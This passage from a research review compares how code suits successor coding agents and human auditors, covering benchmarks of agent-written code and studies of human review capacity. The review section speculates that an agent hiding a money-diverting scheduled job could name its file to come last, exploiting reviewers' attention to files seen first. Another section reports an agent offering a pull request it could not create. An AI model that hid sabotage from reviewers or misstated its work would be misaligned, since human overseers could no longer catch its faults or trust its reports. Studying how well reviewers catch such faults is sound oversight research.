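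In *A Language For Agents* (2026), Ronacher lists what he thinks a language for agents should have, based on his experience with agents. He wants explicit types, names that a plain text search can find, and code that makes sense when an agent has loaded only a few files. He would avoid macros (code that writes other code) and importing a function under a different name. Programmers used to accept some of these features to save typing, which matters less when an agent does the typing.

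Nearly everything on the list would also help an auditor. Ronacher complains that reviewers struggle to work out types that nobody has written down. He has also experimented with functions that must declare what they need from outside, such as the current time or the database. If the language enforced such declarations, an auditor of the refund code could see at once which functions could access customers' accounts and rule out the rest.

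### Where their needs part

Comments are one source of conflict, because every comment an agent reads uses tokens. In one of Trivedi and Schmitt's pairs, the clean side had about 8,000 more lines of comments, and the agent read 1.2% more tokens there than on the messy side. After they removed redundant comments and evened out the rest, it read 18% fewer. Some of that drop came from shorter files, and they caution that the cleanup involved a lot of manual work. They also point out that a single comment about keeping two files in sync can lead an agent to the right place. This fits the evidence on handoff notes, where agents gained most from information they couldn't get from the code.

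Neither people nor agents need a comment that repeats the next line of code, but their needs differ for longer explanations, such as a paragraph on how refunds work. A human auditor who has never seen the service may need that paragraph, while an agent can usually work out the mechanics from the code and would have to load the paragraph every time it opened the file.

Layout matters more to people than to models. Wang and Barr's readability measure gives code a lower score when its lines are long or crowded with operators. Models receive the same code as one long sequence of tokens, and line breaks and indentation add to its length. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed this formatting wherever the language allowed it, which shortened the input by 24.5% on average. Ten models were asked to fill in a missing piece of each program, and on average they did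 about as well without the formatting as with it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, solved 79.1% of the tasks with formatting and 80.0% without it.

Agents working on real repositories may be less tolerant of compressed code. *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification* (2026) compressed the code given to an agent using GPT-5-mini for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The input shrank by 42%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 50% to 38%. Shorter input doesn't always save money either. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), Weinberger and Hozez compressed Claude Code's tool results by 38.4%, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Compression sometimes made the agent look things up again or run more tests.

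A team can keep formatted code for people and strip the formatting for agents when that saves money. Pan and colleagues built a tool that removes the layout before a model reads the code and restores it afterwards, in 76 milliseconds on average. Unlike a description in English, the converted code has exactly the same structure as the original, and a program can check this.

A language made for models would be much harder on auditors. The documentation for ilo (2026), an experimental language that is meant for agents to write, compares a small function in Python with its equivalent. Here is a simplified version of that comparison, for a single item:

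```
def total(price, rate):
    tax = price * rate
    return price + tax
```

```
tot p:n r:n>n;t=*p r;+p t
```

Both versions add tax to a price, and neither rounds the result. At a rate of 8.25%, the tax on a $9.99 item is 82.4175 cents. Someone reading the Python version might see the word `tax` and ask what happens to the fraction of a cent, but the ilo version has only a `t`. But unlike the Python version, the ilo version declares that every input is a number, and ilo checks this before the program runs.

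According to the ilo documentation, the original function takes a third as many tokens in ilo as in Python. The documentation also gives the line's length as 20 characters when it is 36, so the token count may be wrong too. More importantly, the finished program doesn't account for most of the tokens an agent uses. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the same 100 problems in four languages. Success rates were mostly similar, but the models produced between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python. OCaml is much rarer than Python in public collections of training code, and the agents kept writing OCaml programs that didn't compile. Models have seen far less ilo than OCaml, so failed attempts could easily use up the tokens ilo saves.

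Familiarity with a language isn't the only thing that affects how well models write it. In *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*, Valim (2026), who created Elixir, points to a Tencent study of 20 languages in which Elixir, a fairly uncommon one, had the highest completion rate. Good tools can also make up for some of the missing training. In *jordanhubbard/nanolang*, Willison (2026) describes trying a new language designed for models. The first program didn't compile, but an agent with examples and the compiler's error messages got one working. InfoQ's *Vercel Labs Ships Zero* (2026) describes another new language, whose designers assume that agents are now the main readers of compiler messages. Making those messages clearer for agents would not make the code harder for an auditor to read.

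For now, though, strong agents often fall back on languages that people know. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to solve problems in deliberately strange languages. For two of these, Brainfuck and Befunge-98, they often wrote Python that generated the required code. An auditor could read the Python instead, if the agent kept it and actually generated the final code from it.

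### How readable agent-written code is

Even if the same code could suit both people and agents, the code that models write may not. In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared Python functions written by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, with functions that people had written for the same 2,735 tasks before 2022. The model's version had the higher automatic readability score in 57% of comparisons on tasks from real projects and 51% on programming puzzles. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the score agreed with human labels only about three-quarters of the time.

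The human and model versions had different faults, though. Ye and colleagues examined pairs of functions by hand, using the most readable of the five models' answers each time. When the human version was less readable, the most common problems were missing comments (60 cases) and inconsistent style (58). When the model's version was less readable, the most common problem was needless complexity (48 cases), followed by comments that repeat the code (24, against three in the human versions). In one example, the comment "Check if the number is greater than 0" sits directly above a line that does exactly that. The models' code also had extra variables and unexplained calls to outside libraries. These faults waste an auditor's time and a successor agent's tokens, so removing them should help both.

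Agents don't often set out to improve readability. Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, searched about 1.4 million commits by coding agents for words such as "readability" and "clarity", and found them in 0.3%. They measured 403 of these commits that changed Python code. The Maintainability Index, a standard measure that combines length and complexity, got worse in 56.1%. The number of separate paths through the code rose in 42.7% and fell in 9.7%.

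This doesn't prove that the code became harder to read. The median drop in the index was only 0.12 on a scale that runs to 100, and the index falls as code gets longer, even when the extra lines make it clearer. Some commits also contained unrelated changes. But a claim of better readability in a commit message is weak evidence that the code became easier to read.

Current models seem able to recognise code that people find hard to read. Wang and Barr made production code less readable in 13 different ways, and their figures imply that GPT-6.1 Sol rated the changed version lower about 95% of the time in Java and 93% in Python. Asking for readable code also helps a little. Ye and colleagues found that adding a description of the desired style or a list of things to avoid to a bare request made the resulting code more readable. However, everything they varied in the prompts explained less than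 30% of the variation in readability.

### An experiment that would settle it

Le and colleagues came close to a fair comparison, but their functions had fewer than 15 lines, and nobody had written any of the versions for a particular reader. In a better experiment, researchers would write two versions of one program of realistic size, such as the shop's refund service. They would follow the best available advice for successor agents in one version and for human auditors in the other, and both would have to pass the same tests. The researchers would then plant the same faults in each, including the missing cent and a scheduled job that moves leftover money to a private account.

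Agents and experienced programmers would both do two jobs on each version, adding store credit and deciding whether the code can be trusted. If the agents only extended the code and the people only audited it, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the reader or the job. For store credit, the experimenters would record the hidden tests passed, the time taken and the tokens used. For the audit, they would count the planted faults each reader found and the false alarms each raised.

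If one version did at least as well as the other for both readers on both jobs, companies could adopt it as the standard. If each reader did better with its own version, the size of the gaps would matter. A company might pay for 8% more tokens if its auditors found twice as many faults, but probably not if they found one more fault in fifty.

The experiment would need several programs and many participants. When Trivedi and Schmitt repeated the same task on the same code ten times, the largest run typically used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the smallest. People vary a lot too. Hiring the programmers would probably cost the most, while the agents' half would be cheap enough to repeat with weaker and stronger models. Repeating it would show whether Sonnet 4.5's result in the CodeHealth study came from a small sample or from a link that weakens as models improve.

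## What agents lose when they build on agent-written code

A successor agent usually inherits whatever code earlier sessions left behind, rather than code prepared for it. More and more of that code will be agents' work built on other agents' work. Unless agents naturally leave code that their successors can use, someone will have to make them write for successors, just as someone would have to make them write for auditors.

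### Programs that agents keep extending

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build programs in stages. Each of its 36 problems has between three and eight checkpoints, 196 in total, and each checkpoint adds requirements. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text. It then adds support for JavaScript and C++, searches that match the structure of code, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. The agent starts each checkpoint in a new session, with the new requirements and the existing code but not the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only how the program should behave, so the agent chooses the code's structure, and later sessions have to work with that choice.

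To follow what happened to that structure, Orlanski and colleagues used a measure called erosion. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds one. Every function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has just two functions. One has a complexity of 12 and 64 lines, so its mass is 12 × 8 = 96. The other has a complexity of 4 and 36 lines, so its mass is 4 × 6 = 24. Only the larger one is over the limit, which gives

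erosion = 96 / (96 + 24) = 0.8

A high value means that most of the program's decisions are in a few big functions. But the cutoff makes the measure easy to change. If an agent split the larger function into two with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion would drop from 0.8 to 0, even though the program would still make the same decisions.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 by the eighth checkpoint. By then the agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5% of runs.

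Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 human-written open-source Python projects. The comparison is rough because the human projects are different programs with much longer histories. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects, but more slowly than in the agents' programs.

No agent completed any of the 36 problems. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. The figure is low partly because the tests accumulate, so a mistake at the second checkpoint counts against every later one until it is fixed. GPT 5.5 passed all the tests for the newest requirements at 28.1% of checkpoints, so an older feature was broken at nearly half of those. In October 2026, GPT 5.5 still led Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, with 14.3%, but the leaderboard listed no newer models.

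The experiment can't show that the eroded code made later checkpoints fail, because later checkpoints may simply be harder and no agent got the same checkpoint with better code to start from. Orlanski and colleagues found practically no correlation (−0.018) between erosion at one checkpoint and success at the next. Program length predicted success a little better (−0.212), and it predicted the cost of the next checkpoint fairly well (0.502).

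### Tidier code, same test results

Prompts asking for better code reduced verbosity and erosion, but Orlanski and colleagues give conflicting figures for how much. According to their abstract, the prompts cut initial verbosity and erosion by up to a third. The body of the paper gives maximum reductions of 34.8% for verbosity and 62.3% for erosion, and the detailed results support the body's figures. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, average erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT 5.3 Codex (34%), from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT 5.4 (45%) and from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT 5.5 (57%). The abstract's figure is therefore about right for verbosity but too low for erosion.

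From this better start, the code mostly got worse at the same rate as before. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved over the course of the problems when it had the list of bad habits. The prompts also made GPT 5.5 less likely to pass all the tests. It did so at only 9.2% of checkpoints with that list, and at 8.2% when the prompt told it to plan first.

An agent has to weigh a prompt from the start of a session against everything that comes after it. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) instead sent the agent a short message after every step that changed code. They listed the functions it had just edited whose complexity was above 6 and asked it to reduce their complexity. They tested this on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems with four newer models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. In a control condition, agents got the same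 general advice about tidy code after every step, without the measurements.

With only the advice, final erosion ranged from 0.046 for Haiku to 0.696 for Luna. With the measurements, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. The steady decline in the original experiment is therefore avoidable, at least by this measure.

Some of the improvement came from splitting code into helper functions in ways that lowered the erosion score without simplifying the code much. Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion after merging each helper function that had only one caller back into that caller. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained. But splitting isn't necessarily bad. They checked 20 of the largest reductions across their experiments by hand, and in 17 the agent had divided the code into named parts that a programmer could test separately. The number of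 branches also fell by 14% to 21% for the same three models.

The tidier programs did no better on the hidden tests. When agents got reports on both complexity and untested lines, their final programs passed 1.7 percentage points fewer tests than in the control condition, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 fewer to 0.1 more. This figure is a share of individual tests, so it isn't comparable to GPT 5.5's 14.8%. A program that passes 95 of 100 tests gets 95% here but zero on the stricter score. Chapados and colleagues expect simple structure to help in codebases of millions of lines. That is plausible, and OpenAI's clean-up agents are based on the same expectation, but these programs are too small to confirm it. The result also fits the CodeHealth study, in which the strongest agent broke clean and messy code about equally often.

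### The same task on different code

To measure how much inherited code lowers an agent's performance, an experimenter has to give agents the same task with different starting code. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *EvoCode-Bench*. They gave 13 agents 26 tasks, each with 5 to 15 rounds of changing requirements. In one condition, the agent worked on its own code throughout. In the other, it got each round separately, with a reference solution to all the earlier rounds already in place. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher with the reference code. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 78.9 with it and 44.0 on its own code.

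But the two scores follow different rules. When an agent working on its own code failed a round, the task ended and it got nothing for the remaining rounds. An agent that finds one round in five impossible, whatever code it starts from, would score 80 on separate rounds. In a ten-round task, it would have an 80% chance of passing the first round, a 64% chance of passing the first two and a 51% chance of passing the first three, and its average score over all ten rounds would be about 36. The stopping rule alone could therefore produce a gap of 44 points. Shen and colleagues gave each agent four attempts when it worked on its own code, but extra attempts help only if the failures are partly due to chance.

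Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, made a fairer comparison with a method they call CodeThread. They took 1,377 real issues from public projects in ten languages, each with tests that show whether a fix works. For each issue, the procedure was:

1. Delete the contents of the functions involved, keeping their names and inputs.
2. Have an agent write those functions again from an AI-written description.
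3. Keep the agent's version only if it passes every test that the original passed and still fails all the tests for the issue.
4. Give the agent the issue to fix twice, once on the original human code and once on the agent-written version.

The comparison keeps the task and the agent the same, and both versions of the code pass the same tests, so any consistent difference should come from the code.

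Patel and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on issues from four benchmarks. Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations. The largest drop on issues that all four models shared was 13.1 points, when GLM went from 45.2% to 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark with the biggest changes. That drop is an extreme, and the smallest benchmark had only 16 shared issues. The average loss across the full results works out to about five points, with roughly one for GPT-5, five each for Claude and MiniMax, and nine for GLM. But in 36% of the 454 cases where only one of the two versions led to a working fix, it was the agent-written one.

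Patel and colleagues compared the inherited functions on four of the usual measures of code quality, covering complexity and length, and none helped predict which version would lead to a fix. A better predictor was whether the agent's version handled bad input or errors differently from the original. When it did, the odds that only the human version would lead to a fix were 1.83 times as high.

The refund code shows how this could happen. If an order contains no items, `refund_for_item` divides by zero and stops with an error. Suppose another version returns a refund of zero instead. No existing test tries an empty order, so both versions pass. A later session is then asked to alert staff to empty orders, and it writes code that sends an alert when the error occurs. This works with the first version, but the second never produces the error, so staff aren't told about the empty order.

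This mechanism is plausible, but it explains only part of the loss. Patel and colleagues examined 262 cases where the fix worked only on the human code and the agent's version differed in behavior or in how it worked. An AI judge traced the failure to the inherited difference in 21% of these cases. Most of the other failures are unexplained.

### Code debt and inherited test failures

Inherited code can cause trouble in two ways, and people often call both technical debt. Code debt is code that works but is hard to build on, and the remedy is to write better code. An inherited test failure is a fault in the earlier work that the next session takes over along with the code, so the remedy is to catch mistakes before they pass to another session.

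Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built a benchmark called SWE-Maintain to tell them apart. It consists of 100 sequences of three real changes, taken from 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once on code with the developers' own versions of the earlier changes and once on code with the agent's versions, mistakes included. The agents started each task in a fresh session and never saw the tests. Five coding systems, including Claude Code, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

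Both runs start the first task of a sequence from identical code, and their results on that task differed by only 1.8 points, so chance alone doesn't account for much. The table shows the later tasks. Its third column gives the change in the share of new tasks solved when agents worked on their own earlier code. The last two columns use a stricter standard, under which the tests for all earlier tasks must also pass.

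| Later tasks | Pairs | New task solved (change) | All tests pass, on developers' code | All tests pass, on agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| Same, without tasks already solved or impossible to check | 619 | −1.1 points | 54.3% | 57.0% |

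Two-thirds of the later tasks began with code that already failed an earlier test, and agents almost never fixed it. They also did worse on the new task when they started from failing code, even though nobody had asked them to fix the earlier failure.

In one project, a library for reading files that list changes to code, a fault spread from one task to the next. Claude Code first had to let the library accept such a list as plain text. The developer had wrapped the text so that the library could read it like an open file. The agent instead split the text into lines, which removed the line endings, and its code failed the hidden tests. The next task was to add the same ability to another part of the library. The agent succeeded when it started from the developer's code, but when it started from its own, it found the line-splitting, copied it and failed again.

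When the earlier tests passed, the disadvantage disappeared. On the stricter standard, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents make their successors' work harder mainly by leaving code that fails tests, not by writing code that is hard to maintain.

The evidence for this is good but slightly weaker than it looks, because the −5.6 and the +2.7 come from different standards. Under the stricter standard, the change is from −14.0 to +2.7. Under the standard that counts only the new task, it is from −5.6 to −1.1, and the interval for −1.1 runs from −3.8 to +1.6. These results are consistent with agents losing two or three points on new tasks because of code debt.

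Pan and colleagues also looked for features of the earlier code that made the next task go wrong. They tried six, including the size and complexity of the change, and none was clearly linked to failure. The clearest pattern was that the next session was more likely to succeed, and used about 14% fewer tokens, if the agent's earlier change had already touched the functions the next task needed. They call this analysis exploratory because it depends on only 89 cases in which the two runs had different outcomes.

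### Why the two experiments differ

CodeThread used only agent-written code that passed its tests, and agents still scored about five points lower when they built on it. SWE-Maintain found no measurable loss in the same situation. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

The most important difference is probably how the tasks were made. In CodeThread, the agent rewrites the functions that the next issue concerns, so the successor can hardly avoid its work. The changes in SWE-Maintain are small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions. More than a quarter of the later tasks don't depend on the earlier ones, and 39% don't touch any file that an earlier developer's change had touched. Who wrote the earlier change won't matter much to a successor working elsewhere in the project.

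Passing the tests also means different things in SWE-Maintain and CodeThread. In SWE-Maintain, the tests for each change check the behaviour its instruction asked for, and Pan and colleagues confirmed that they fail without the change. In CodeThread, the agent's functions have to pass the project's existing tests, which may not cover cases such as an empty order or a missing value. Two versions can pass such tests but handle errors differently, and this difference best predicted trouble in CodeThread.

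Good tests don't remove this risk entirely. In another SWE-Maintain sequence, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The developer defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent corrected only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and for the next one. Code that the developers added later relied on the shared names, so 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version.

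Each experiment also kept only some of its cases. In SWE-Maintain, the group with no disadvantage consists of sequences where the agent had got everything right so far, and these were easier. Even when working on the developers' code, agents fully succeeded at 54.3% of the tasks in this group, compared with 23.7% of the tasks where their own code was already failing. CodeThread dropped any agent version that passed some of the tests for the next issue. This keeps the comparison clean but removes cases where the agent's code might have given its successor a head start. For each model, between 186 and 233 of the 441 issues from SWE-bench Verified remained.

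Finally, the experiments have no model in common, and models vary a lot. GPT-5's loss of about one point in CodeThread is almost the same as the 1.1 points in SWE-Maintain, but GLM's loss is nine points. A newer model might write functions that fit the rest of a project better, or it might work better with functions that don't fit, but a comparison across two different sets of tasks can't show which.

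The two results suggest that a successor agent loses most when the code it inherits is wrong. It loses less, and sometimes nothing, when the code passes thorough tests. The remaining risk is greatest when the successor has to change functions that another agent wrote and the tests barely cover errors and unusual input.

### Writing for successors isn't enough

This complicates the case for putting successor agents first. Much of the advice on writing for agents concerns structure, such as small functions, consistent patterns and limits on file size. In these experiments, the next session's success depended heavily on whether the earlier work was correct and little on how it was structured. Pan and colleagues advise teams to keep the tests from earlier tasks and run them after every change an agent makes. They add that people don't need to review the code for style to protect later maintenance.

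The advice to keep running old tests is sound and takes little effort to follow. The point about style is too strong for its evidence, which comes from sequences of three tasks in small projects, half of which had under 1,750 lines of Python. Structure may matter more after hundreds of tasks. The link between program length and cost in SlopCodeBench also suggests that long, complex code can cost more to work on even when agents get it right.

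SWE-Maintain also hid the tests from the agents, whereas agents in a company can usually run the project's tests and see what they have broken. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, and few teams would accept that and move on to the next task. Good testing should therefore prevent many of these failures, and a handoff note that recorded an unsolved problem would warn the successor about others.

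Neither would help with the missing cent, because the first session's test passes and its note is accurate. To protect the session that adds store credit, someone has to notice that the test expects the wrong result. An auditor needs to know this too, so the two readers have the same interest on this point.

Telling agents that their readers are other agents doesn't guarantee useful code either. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) tested this with libraries, which are collections of code that other programs call. In fifteen tasks across four languages, an agent designed a library and other agents wrote programs with it. Each library's score depended on how correct and simple those programs were, compared with expert programs that used an established library. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, scoring 4.9% above the established libraries. However, in eleven of the fifteen tasks, the agents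 largely reproduced the established design, which people had designed for human programmers.

In another condition, the designers learned that only agents would use the library, and they could test it on other agents first. They copied fewer existing designs, and programs written with their libraries got shorter, but the results still fell just short of the established libraries. When programs were longer than necessary, it was usually because the library was rigid or awkward to use, and less often because it lacked features. The established libraries may have done better partly because models have seen their designs many times in training. An agent that invents a new design for its successors gives up that advantage.

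All of these experiments measure what agents lose. CodeThread did not test people fixing issues in agent-written code, because Patel and colleagues would have had to recruit many developers who knew the projects. They suggest trying it on a smaller set of issues. The results could well differ for people. In SlopCodeBench, erosion barely predicted whether the next session would succeed, but an engineer taking over during an outage may well struggle with a 240-line main function. The engineer could also be better than an agent at spotting a function that hides errors it should report.

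## How well human reviewers can audit agent-written code

Studies done long before agents wrote code found that reviewers miss many of the problems in the code they read. This matters because the case for writing code for human auditors depends on auditors finding those problems.

### Review before agents

In the 1970s, Michael Fagan of IBM developed code inspection, a formal review in which people with assigned roles met to go through a program together. Most teams now review pull requests instead, which is a lighter process (Newman, Bird and colleagues, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026).

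In 2013, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird published a study of what this lighter process achieves at Microsoft. Developers and managers there said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews found fewer defects than people expected and did more to spread knowledge of the code around the team. Reviewers also found it hard to understand the changes they were reading. Companies have tried to make changes easier to understand by keeping them small, and a 2018 study of Google by Sadowski and colleagues found that reviewers there almost always dealt with very small changes.

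To find out how many faults reviewers catch, an experimenter has to plant some. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that did this with 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students. Each participant first added three features to a 3,000-line version of an arcade game, to become familiar with the code. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes in seven files, which contained three planted faults. Half of the participants got all the changes in one pull request, and the others got them split by topic into two.

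The 14 people who reviewed the changes in a single pull request found 20 of a possible 42 faults, and the 14 who reviewed them split into two pull requests found 17, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall, participants caught 44% of the faults. Splitting the changes did reduce false alarms, from six to one.

The 44% figure depends on how hard those three faults were, so it isn't a general detection rate. But the conditions were better than many auditors can expect. The program was tiny, the participants had just worked on it, and they were told to check whether the changes worked correctly. A fault an agent had tried to hide would presumably be harder to find than these ordinary mistakes.

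Reviewers also don't spread their attention evenly. In an experiment in *First Come First Served* (2022), participants reviewed changes to five files, with one fault in the first file and another in the last. Half saw the files in reverse order. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that reviewers had substantially higher odds of finding a fault in a file they inspected first. If a review tool lists files by name, an agent trying to hide a scheduled job could give the file a name near the end of the alphabet.

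### How long a million lines would take

The arcade game experiment also gives a reading speed. Participants with a single pull request took 853 seconds on average to review about 100 lines:

100 lines ÷ 853 seconds × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 420 lines per hour

At that speed, reading the million lines that Lopopolo's team produced in five months would take about 2,400 hours. Three engineers working 40 hours a week have about 2,600 hours in five months, so reading all of it would have taken nearly all their working time.

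This is probably an underestimate, because it counts only the lines in the repository at the end and assumes a reading speed at which people missed more than half of the faults. Even split among all seven engineers, the reading would take each of them more than three hours a day, and that is before their output rose.

### What companies did with the extra code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit engineers' spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

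The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at roughly half. AI reviewers covered 19% of pull requests at the start and 84% at the end.

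The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Each person did roughly the same amount of considered review while the amount of code grew. These figures also imply that about nine times as many pull requests as before went through with no human review.

The typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61, so it seems unlikely that reviewers had half as much to say about each one. Still, a reviewer may approve a pull request without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong.

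Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code than to open a new feature. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because these measures miss many defects. For example, nobody would have undone the refund change until somebody noticed the missing cent.

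Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared many more companies before and after they adopted coding agents, and found that reviews took longer and drew more comments, and that more of the changes needed revision. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. In the August version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, but the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work.

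Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises a November update by Chen and Stratton that covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Pull requests rose by 35.7%, and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Part of the increase in approval time came from a longer wait for a reviewer, but the review itself also took 58.5% longer. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms cut coding labour by 22.7% and raised review labour by 43.4%. Finished work rose by 13.7%. That result is borderline and slightly above the limit in the August version, so these estimates may still change.

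Earlier the same week, Woodruff had written that most teams faced with this much code approve it without really reading it, and that what they ship breaks more often. He withdrew both claims after reading the update, which found no significant change in bug reports per developer. He now thinks reviews take longer because reviewers are catching bad code and sending it back. That is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. The review times probably include hours spent waiting for a reply. Woodruff also points out that bug reports are a poor guide to outages, and that firms which pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most.

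The two studies conflict less than they seem to. At the company with a public target for merged pull requests, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to merge after a person first looked at them, and they drew 9% more human comments than others of similar size. So reviewers there closely examined some of the AI-written code, but a shrinking share of all pull requests got written comments. The company had also begun to approve some changes automatically, whereas Chen and Stratton's averages presumably cover firms with many different policies.

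Other economists have found the same kind of bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. If the elasticity were zero, production would need the two in fixed proportions, so more AI effort would add nothing without more human effort. At 0.25, AI can replace only a little of the human effort.

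Hiring more reviewers has limited value because new hires don't know the code. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data. Until recently, most of them would have learned it by writing it. When agents write the code, reading other people's pull requests becomes one of the few ways left to learn a codebase. One developer told Newman and colleagues that review was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". A company that reviews less of its code will therefore, over time, have fewer people able to review it. This is Naur's problem again, because a team that stops building a theory of its program can't audit it either.

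### What reviewers understand

In a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, while 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey, as Kerner notes in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026), and it has an obvious interest in the finding that human reviewers can't keep up because it sells AI code review.

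The missing cent is one such detail. A reviewer who understood that the refund code was meant to split an order evenly could approve the code in good conscience.

Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers in July and August 2026 and interviewed 24 others. All of them worked at one large software company, apparently Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. The table shows how many respondents ran into each problem in at least half of their reviews, and how many said the problem had become more or less common since people began writing code with AI.

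| Problem | At least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code broke conventions of style or architecture | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

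By these accounts, the code hasn't become noticeably less conventional, and descriptions have improved. Reviewers complain much more about the size of changes and about authors who don't know why the code is the way it is. One interviewee described asking an author for a reason and being told, "AI just did this and I left it like that". Another said a colleague's good record used to justify a lighter review, but now every pull request needs as much scrutiny as an intern's.

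Only 9% of the people emailed the survey responded, and they were comparing the present with their memory of the past. People may also be worse at noticing that code has become harder to follow than at noticing that there is more of it.

Reviewers on public projects also comment differently on agent-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. On agent-written code, the figure was 17%. Reviewers just said what to change, without a question or a criticism, in 33% of opening comments on agent-written code and 12% on human-written code.

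It seems more likely that reviewers ask fewer questions about agent-written code because they see less point in asking than because the code is easier to understand. A human author can explain what they had in mind, but a later agent session may have no more information about the reason than the reviewer does. Conversations about agent-written code also ran 11.8% longer. In one, an agent offered to create a separate pull request, and the reviewer had to ask where it was before learning that the agent couldn't make one.

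The comparison is imperfect because Zhong and colleagues counted code as agent-written only if an agent's account opened the pull request. Code that an agent wrote and a person submitted was therefore counted as human-written, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are. The data also end in November 2025, and only 6,519 of the conversations involved people reviewing agents' code.

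### Understanding code that an agent wrote for you

Surveys and comments are indirect evidence of understanding. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding directly with 54 computer science students, who each built a web game based on tic-tac-toe. The students were randomly assigned to work with either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot. The chatbot showed only short, generic snippets, so students using it had to write or adapt the code themselves.

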